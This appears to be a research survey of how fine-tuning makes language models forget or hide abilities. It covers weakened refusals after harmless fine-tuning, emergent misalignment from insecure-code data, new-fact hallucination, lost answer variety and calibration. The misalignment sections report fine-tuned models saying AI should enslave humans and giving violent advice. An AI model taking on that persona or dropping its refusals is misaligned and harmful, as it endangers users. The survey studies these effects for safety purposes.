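Abilities that fine-tuning has only hidden can be lost if training goes on long enough. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (Luo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tracked this change in small transformers trained on an artificial grammar. Each symbol in the grammar had six interchangeable expansions, and the fine-tuning text used only three of them, so the models had nothing new to learn. The omitted expansions soon fell from half of the models' output to almost none. But when an omitted expansion appeared in the context, the models still represented it the same way as its synonyms and used it to predict what came next. They lost this ability only after orders of magnitude more training steps.

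Suppression of output and loss of understanding depend on the learning rate η in different ways. Adam moves each weight by about η per step, so the distance after t steps is about ηt if the steps all point the same way, but only about η√t if their directions are random. Covering a distance D therefore takes about D/η steps in the first case and (D/η)² in the second. In experiments at three learning rates, suppression followed the first formula and loss of understanding followed the second, which is consistent with random noise in the updates causing the loss. At a tenth of the learning rate, suppression would take 10 times as many steps and real loss 100 times as many. This is another reason lower rates may protect old abilities, even when training continues long enough to learn the new task.

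The gap between a model ceasing to show an ability and starting to lose it can be short. Luo, Lee and colleagues pretrained an eight-layer transformer on English and French, then fine-tuned it on English alone. The model stopped writing French well before step 100, and its representations of French began to deteriorate soon after step 100. It recovered French immediately if they added French back before the deterioration, but relearned it much more slowly if they did so afterwards.

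Relearning speed, however, doesn't reliably show whether an ability survived. When Luo, Lee and colleagues retrained one of the grammar models, it took longer to relearn the lowest-level rules than a new network took to learn them, even while the old representations were intact. It relearned the top-level rules faster than a new network learned them, even after the old representations were gone. A model may relearn quickly just because it already knows the vocabulary and the form of the answers.

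A good control has to match that background knowledge. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) compares facts a model had learned and forgotten with facts it had never learned, using the same names, possible answers and sentence patterns for both. The model relearned the forgotten facts faster in all three runs, with an average advantage of 0.177 nats. Facts for which the model had learned a wrong answer showed no such advantage. This is good evidence that the model kept a trace specific to each forgotten fact, but that trace may be too weak for any prompt to elicit the fact.

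### Which abilities survive

The case that fine-tuning hides abilities rather than removing them is strongest for answer formats and instruction following. These can change within a few hundred training steps, and a new prompt or a small change to the activations often restores them without supplying any answers.

Forgotten facts can be partly hidden or lost. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) taught a model facts one after another by repeating a statement of each. Facts that the model could no longer answer questions about had kept about 69% of the log-probability they had gained in training, and most of the wrong answers gave the newest fact instead. The older facts were partly intact, but a newer one interfered with recall. However, Marek and colleagues found that in a model close to its storage capacity, new knowledge has to displace some of the old.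 Prompting cannot recover knowledge that is no longer in the weights.

The evidence is most limited for long written reasoning and coding. Most of the retraining and probing experiments used counting, grammar or invented facts, which are much simpler. Recovering old skills with the starting model's help doesn't show whether the fine-tuned model had kept them, because the skills then come from the starting model's weights.

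## Tests of safety, factual accuracy and variety of answers

A fine-tuned model can keep its benchmark scores and still behave differently. It may answer requests it used to refuse, give malicious advice, state more falsehoods, or give nearly the same reply each time someone repeats a question. Some of these changes are forgetting, in which the model loses behavior it learned in earlier training. Others happen because the model learns something unintended from the new data. Replaying old data is a natural remedy for forgetting, but unintended learning may call for different fine-tuning data.

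### Refusals after harmless fine-tuning

Developers train chat models to refuse dangerous requests. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, found that ordinary fine-tuning can weaken those refusals even when the data contain nothing harmful. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model with full fine-tuning, for one epoch each. The data were Alpaca and Dolly, two collections of everyday instructions with answers, and LLaVA-Instruct, which has questions about images. They then gave the models 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 rate each reply from 1 to 5 for harm. The percentage of replies with the worst rating rose in every case:

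| Model and training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Alpaca | 5.5 | 31.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Dolly | 4.5 | 23.9 |
| Llama 2, Alpaca | 0.3 | 16.1 |
| Llama 2, Dolly | 0.6 | 12.1 |
| Llama 2, LLaVA-Instruct | 0.0 | 18.8 |

For Llama 2, Qi and colleagues followed the official recipe, with a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and a batch size of 128. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally weakened refusals more. A lower rate might therefore have preserved more refusals, as lower rates preserved other abilities in later experiments. Longer training did not always add to the damage, and Qi and colleagues suggest this is because heavily overfitted models also became worse at answering harmful requests.

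Models released after 2023 also refused less often once fine-tuned in the 2026 reasoning experiments by Ren, Wang and colleagues. Those experiments started from base models, so lost safety training is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several proposed reasons why fine-tuning weakens refusals. One is that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a reply, so a small change in those tokens' probabilities can turn a refusal into an answer. Another is that refusals depend on a small share of the weights. A third is that models drift back towards their pretrained behaviour because pretraining used far more data than safety training did. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) argues that harmless fine-tuning disrupts a mechanism near the output that triggers refusals, and that this explains why refusals are fragile but recoverable.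 On that account, the ability to refuse is hidden rather than lost, like many of the abilities in the probing studies.

But unintended learning could also contribute to weaker refusals. Instruction datasets consist almost entirely of requests followed by helpful answers, so a model could learn from them to answer every request. Training on plain text without requests would help separate this effect from forgetting. If refusals weakened just as much, forgetting would be the better explanation. A linear probe could also show whether the fine-tuned model still distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones internally.

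### Broad misalignment from narrow data

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, describe how fine-tuning on insecure code can make a model give misaligned answers to unrelated questions, an effect they first reported in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw and no comment pointing it out. The model then wrote insecure code for more than 80% of new coding requests. It also gave misaligned answers 20% of the time to questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Some answers said that AI should enslave humans, and others gave violent or illegal advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

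Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. They sampled answers to eight open-ended questions, discarded incoherent answers and had GPT-4o score the rest for harm. The rate of harmful answers was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

Betley and colleagues also trained control models. Models trained to answer the same kind of request with secure code did not become broadly misaligned. Neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class about security. Since that control used the same outputs as the original experiment, learning to write insecure code can't be the whole cause. Betley and colleagues suggest that what matters is the assistant's apparent intent in the training examples.

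Emergent misalignment also differs from a loss of refusals. Models trained on insecure code usually still refused explicitly harmful requests, while models trained to comply with such requests did not become broadly misaligned. A safety test that only counts refusals could therefore miss emergent misalignment.

Forgotten safety training doesn't explain the effect, because it also appears in models that never had that training. Betley and colleagues found it in a base model, the 32-billion-weight Qwen2.5-Coder, but that result needs some caution. The model answered everything in code, so they had to put their questions inside a programming task, where insecure code and misaligned answers are hard to tell apart. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) give cleaner evidence in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They produced similar misalignment in a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI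 had never trained to refuse. They also produced it with wrong advice in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, while correct advice on the same subjects had no such effect.

### LoRA, full fine-tuning and emergent misalignment

Much of the evidence from open models comes from LoRA. Betley's group used LoRA of rank 32 on Qwen2.5-Coder, and they did not say in their article whether they trained all of GPT-4o's weights. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on the general 32-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model, using the same insecure code and number of steps. They found that 3.4% of answers were both coherent and misaligned after LoRA, compared with 0.3% after full fine-tuning.

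Full fine-tuning does not always prevent broad misalignment, though. The model fully fine-tuned on openly bad medical advice gave misaligned answers about 19% of the time. According to Drake and Eberstadt, earlier studies that found the effect with full fine-tuning had also used openly harmful text. They propose that a restricted update can easily fit the insecure code by making the model misbehave broadly, whereas full fine-tuning has enough freedom to learn only the narrow behaviour. Their result comes from a single model family, and the effect varied with LoRA's rank and learning rate, so the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning could be different in other settings.

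### Why narrow data can change conduct in general

In the insecure-code experiments, every training prompt is a request for code, so the loss does not depend on how the model answers anything else. A model can fit the data either by learning only to write insecure code or by taking on the character of someone who harms users, which also produces insecure code. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes work in which researchers argue that the second, broader solution is more stable and reaches a lower loss than the first.

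Wang and colleagues looked for such a character inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder to break its activations into about 2.1 million features, then searched for those that became more active after fine-tuning on bad advice. One of these features responded to text by toxic characters. Adding it to the original model's activations caused misaligned answers, and subtracting it from a misaligned model's activations suppressed them. These interventions are better evidence that the feature helps cause misalignment than its rise in activity alone.

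In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis on four open models. When they strengthened a single feature in a normal model, up to 62% of its answers became misaligned. They traced the features to web pages of the kind used in pretraining, many of them stories about villains and domination. If they are right, fine-tuning amplifies behaviour the model had already learned from its pretraining text.

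*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues instead that training on insecure code erodes the model's earlier alignment, which would make the effect a kind of forgetting. Some evidence supports this. Vetter and colleagues found that misaligned fine-tuning also suppressed features connected with safety and with the model's identity as an assistant. Drake and Eberstadt saw a large drift back towards the base model, but only the movement towards the harmful character was specific to misalignment.

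The character doesn't fully explain the misaligned answers either. When Drake and Eberstadt steered the model away from it during full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, the share of misaligned answers rose from about 19% to 28%, and in a 7-billion-weight model it rose from about 24% to 50%. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) calls the cause contested, because researchers have supported each explanation with different data, models and training methods.

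Unintended learning seems to be the main cause, along with some forgetting. The controls are the strongest evidence for this, because training on secure code is similar in amount and task and should cause similar forgetting. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* extends this approach by pairing each harmful dataset with a matched harmless one and measuring refusals, coherence and capability alongside eight kinds of misaligned behaviour.

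Stopping training early enough to avoid misalignment can also limit how well the model learns its task. When Betley and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Coder every 10 steps, the probability of misaligned choices was rising steadily after about 40 steps, while the model was still improving at the task. Changing the data works better. Drake and Eberstadt cut misaligned answers from 4.75% to zero with inoculation, which adds a prompt during training to account for the bad behaviour. Misalignment is also easy to reverse. In Wang's experiments, further training on 200 harmless examples removed the misalignment that insecure code had caused.

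### New facts and errors about old ones

Fine-tuning data often contain facts that were absent from the model's earlier training. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested how learning these new facts affects the model's recall of facts it learned earlier. They used PaLM 2-S, a base model from Google, and short questions such as where a place is or who founded a company.

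To find out which facts the model had already learned, they asked it each question with ten different sets of worked examples. For each set, they recorded the model's most probable answer and 16 random samples, for a total of 170 answers per question. They counted a fact as unknown if none of these answers was correct, which was the case for 36% of the facts. They then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested the trained models on separate questions, which the models could answer only from what they had learned before fine-tuning.

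The models learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Test accuracy peaked after 5 to 10 epochs, when a model had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. At that point, leaving the unknown examples out of training made almost no difference. By 50 epochs the models had learned everything, and the unknown examples had become harmful. A linear formula fitted the results closely:

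$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,K - 8.3\,U$$

K is the share of the training set made up of known examples that the model has learned so far, and U is the same share for unknown examples. If half the training examples are unknown, learning all of them raises U from 0 to 0.5, which should lower accuracy by 4.15 points. Measured accuracy fell by 4.2 points, from 43.0% at the best epoch to 38.8% at the last.

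Gekhman and colleagues also trained models on facts of only one kind. The table gives accuracy in percent, at the best epoch and after 50 epochs. A fact is "highly known" if the starting model's most probable answer was correct with all ten sets of examples.

| Facts in the training set | All test questions: best, last | Highly known facts: best, last |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5, 40.0 | 98.7, 98.4 |
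| Top answer sometimes correct | 43.6, 43.2 | 98.4, 97.5 |
| Only random samples correct | 39.2, 35.4 | 95.0, 73.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5, 25.8 | 95.6, 55.8 |

After 50 epochs of training on unknown facts, the model got nearly half of the highly known facts wrong. Fifty epochs on highly known facts did almost no harm, so the length of training alone doesn't explain the damage. The best overall results came from training on facts that the starting model got right only some of the time, perhaps because this taught it to use knowledge it could not yet retrieve reliably.

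Gekhman and colleagues think the model learns to give answers that its own knowledge doesn't support. Accuracy also fell on seven kinds of question absent from training, which supports this view. But forgetting could cause the same drop. The starting model gives unknown answers a low probability, so they produce large gradients, and the updates could disturb other facts. The harm was also smaller on the absent kinds of question than on those in training, with a coefficient of −3.0 compared with −8.3, which suggests that part of the damage comes from interference between similar questions.

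Replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know" removed much of the problem. With the half-unknown training set, wrong answers fell from 57% of all questions under ordinary training to about 22% at the best epoch, and from 61% to about 21% at the last. Correct answers fell less, from 43.0% to about 36% at the best epoch and from 38.8% to about 34% at the last. The model now skipped more than 40% of the questions, and it got 61.8% of those it answered right at both epochs.

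Later work gives more support to interference. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a finding that after a model learns new facts, the names in those facts become more probable even in unrelated contexts. Similarly, in the 2026 experiment where a model was taught facts one after another, most of its wrong answers gave the newest fact.

Zheng's method of retraining on half of the old questions would help show whether the model still has the facts it now gets wrong. Until someone runs that test on real facts, the practical advice from Gekhman and colleagues is to stop training early, or to remove or relabel examples the model doesn't know. Their evidence comes from one model and short answers, and sorting the facts into known and unknown took more than 15 million model runs. The self-distillation method from 2026 taught new facts more reliably than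 SFT, so it may be another remedy, but it needs the same test on old facts.

### Why one reference answer narrows the output

SFT trains a model to give high probability to the answers in the training set, which usually has only one per prompt. Other good answers can therefore lose probability, even though many researchers describe the forward KL, which SFT minimises, as covering all the modes of a distribution.

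If a prompt has ten equally good answers and the training set contains only one, the forward KL is lowest when the model gives that answer a probability of 1 and the other nine a probability of 0. If all ten were in the data, it would be lowest when each had a probability of 0.1. Pretraining also has one next token per position, but it covers so much text that similar contexts continue in many different ways. A small fine-tuning set has less of this variety, and repeated epochs push the model closer to the single answers in the set.

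Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, make this argument and propose a different loss, called GEM. In ordinary SFT, each wrong token's logit falls in proportion to its probability p_k. GEM replaces p_k in the gradient with

$$s_k = \frac{p_k^{1/\beta}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\beta}}$$

where β is between 0 and 1. This sharpens the distribution, so the model's favourite token takes more of the downward push and unlikely tokens take less. In the earlier example with "vast" as the target, the ordinary step changes the logits of "huge", "enormous" and "vast" by −0.7, −0.2 and +0.9. With β = 0.7, the GEM step is about −0.81, −0.14 and +0.95. If the target is "huge", which the model already favours, GEM raises its logit by 0.19 instead of 0.3.

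Li, Chen and colleagues trained the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 base model on about 61,000 conversations for three epochs, once with ordinary SFT and once with GEM. The entropy of the output was 0.42 after SFT and 0.76 after GEM. On a set of Python problems, the two models solved about the same share at the first attempt (32.7% and 32.6%). With 100 attempts per problem, the GEM model found a correct solution to 82.5% and the SFT model to 75.5%. The GEM model's scores on six general benchmarks fell by an average of 0.3 points, compared with 1.5 for the SFT model.

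They interpret this as a sign that variety and prior knowledge decline together. But GEM also left the weights closer to their starting values than ordinary SFT did, and they trained both models at the same learning rate, 2 × 10⁻⁵. Ordinary SFT at a lower rate might have kept some of the same variety and knowledge.

### Measured loss of variety

*Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* measured the narrowing in six models with 8 to 14 billion weights, trained on the Alpaca instructions. All the training used QLoRA, a form of LoRA that compresses the frozen weights to 4 bits, so the results are only indirect evidence about full fine-tuning. The models answered each prompt several times, and the study scored how much the wording of the answers overlapped, from 0 to 100. For short writing prompts the overlap was:

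| Model | Before SFT | After SFT | After TOFU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 12 billion weights | 12.7 | 44.5 | 21.2 |
| OLMo 2, 13 billion | 13.9 | 45.0 | 21.3 |
| Pythia, 12 billion | 8.4 | 35.9 | 16.1 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12.2 | 44.5 | 20.9 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 31.5 | 44.9 | 24.1 |
| Phi-4, 14 billion | 17.6 | 46.6 | 21.8 |

Overlap between answers rose in all six models. Some of the lost variety probably wasn't worth keeping, since rambling answers also vary, and SFT improved every model's quality ratings. But TOFU, the study's own loss function, kept the overlap much lower, with ratings only 0.1 to 0.3 points below those for SFT on a five-point scale.

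TOFU addresses two possible causes of narrowing, which are that the model forgets alternatives from pretraining and that it ignores rare patterns in the fine-tuning data. It combines GEM, to limit forgetting, with focal loss, which gives less weight to tokens that the model already predicts well. Each also reduced overlap when used alone (in OLMo 2, to 27.0 with GEM and 29.0 with focal loss). This is consistent with there being two causes but doesn't prove it, because both losses also reduce how strongly training raises the probability of targets that are already probable.

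The extra variety helped in mathematics. In one test, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 mathematics model trained with TOFU found at least one correct answer to 38.6% of the problems over repeated attempts, compared with 30.9% after ordinary SFT. Its average success rate per attempt was slightly lower (14.7% against 15.1%), so the gain came from trying more approaches.

A model's answers can also become less varied because the reference answers were. If all the reference answers share a style, a model that adopts it has learned its task, whether or not the trainer wanted that style everywhere. To check whether this explains the narrowing, a researcher could collect many human answers to each test prompt, written in the required style, and compare their variety with that of the model's answers. If the model's answers are much less varied, it has overfitted or forgotten alternatives. Including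 one of the missing alternatives in the prompt would then help to distinguish overfitting from forgetting. In the artificial-grammar experiments by Luo, Lee and colleagues, the narrowing began as a learned preference and became forgetting only much later.

### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that answers it gives a 70% probability are correct 70% of the time. Maximizing log-likelihood encourages this in principle, because if similar questions have answer A in 70% of cases and answer B in 30%, the expected loss is lowest when the model gives A and B those probabilities.

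Repeated training on one answer per prompt can undo this for the same reason that it narrows the output. Suppose the model memorises examples whose answer was A and comes to give A a probability of 0.99 on new questions of this kind. Its expected loss on them rises from 0.61 to 1.39, because it gives B a probability of only 0.01 and B is correct in 30% of cases. Its accuracy stays at 70% because A is still its first choice.

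Accuracy tests can't detect overconfidence that leaves the model's first choice unchanged. A calibration test groups answers by the model's stated or calculated probability and compares each group with its actual success rate. Dividing all the logits by a constant above 1 before the softmax lowers the model's confidence without changing its first choice. If one constant, chosen on separate questions, restores calibration across many kinds of question, fine-tuning has mostly made the model too confident in general. If calibration stays poor on particular subjects, the model may have lost the ability to distinguish its reliable answers from its unreliable ones there, or it may have learned from the new data to sound certain about those subjects.
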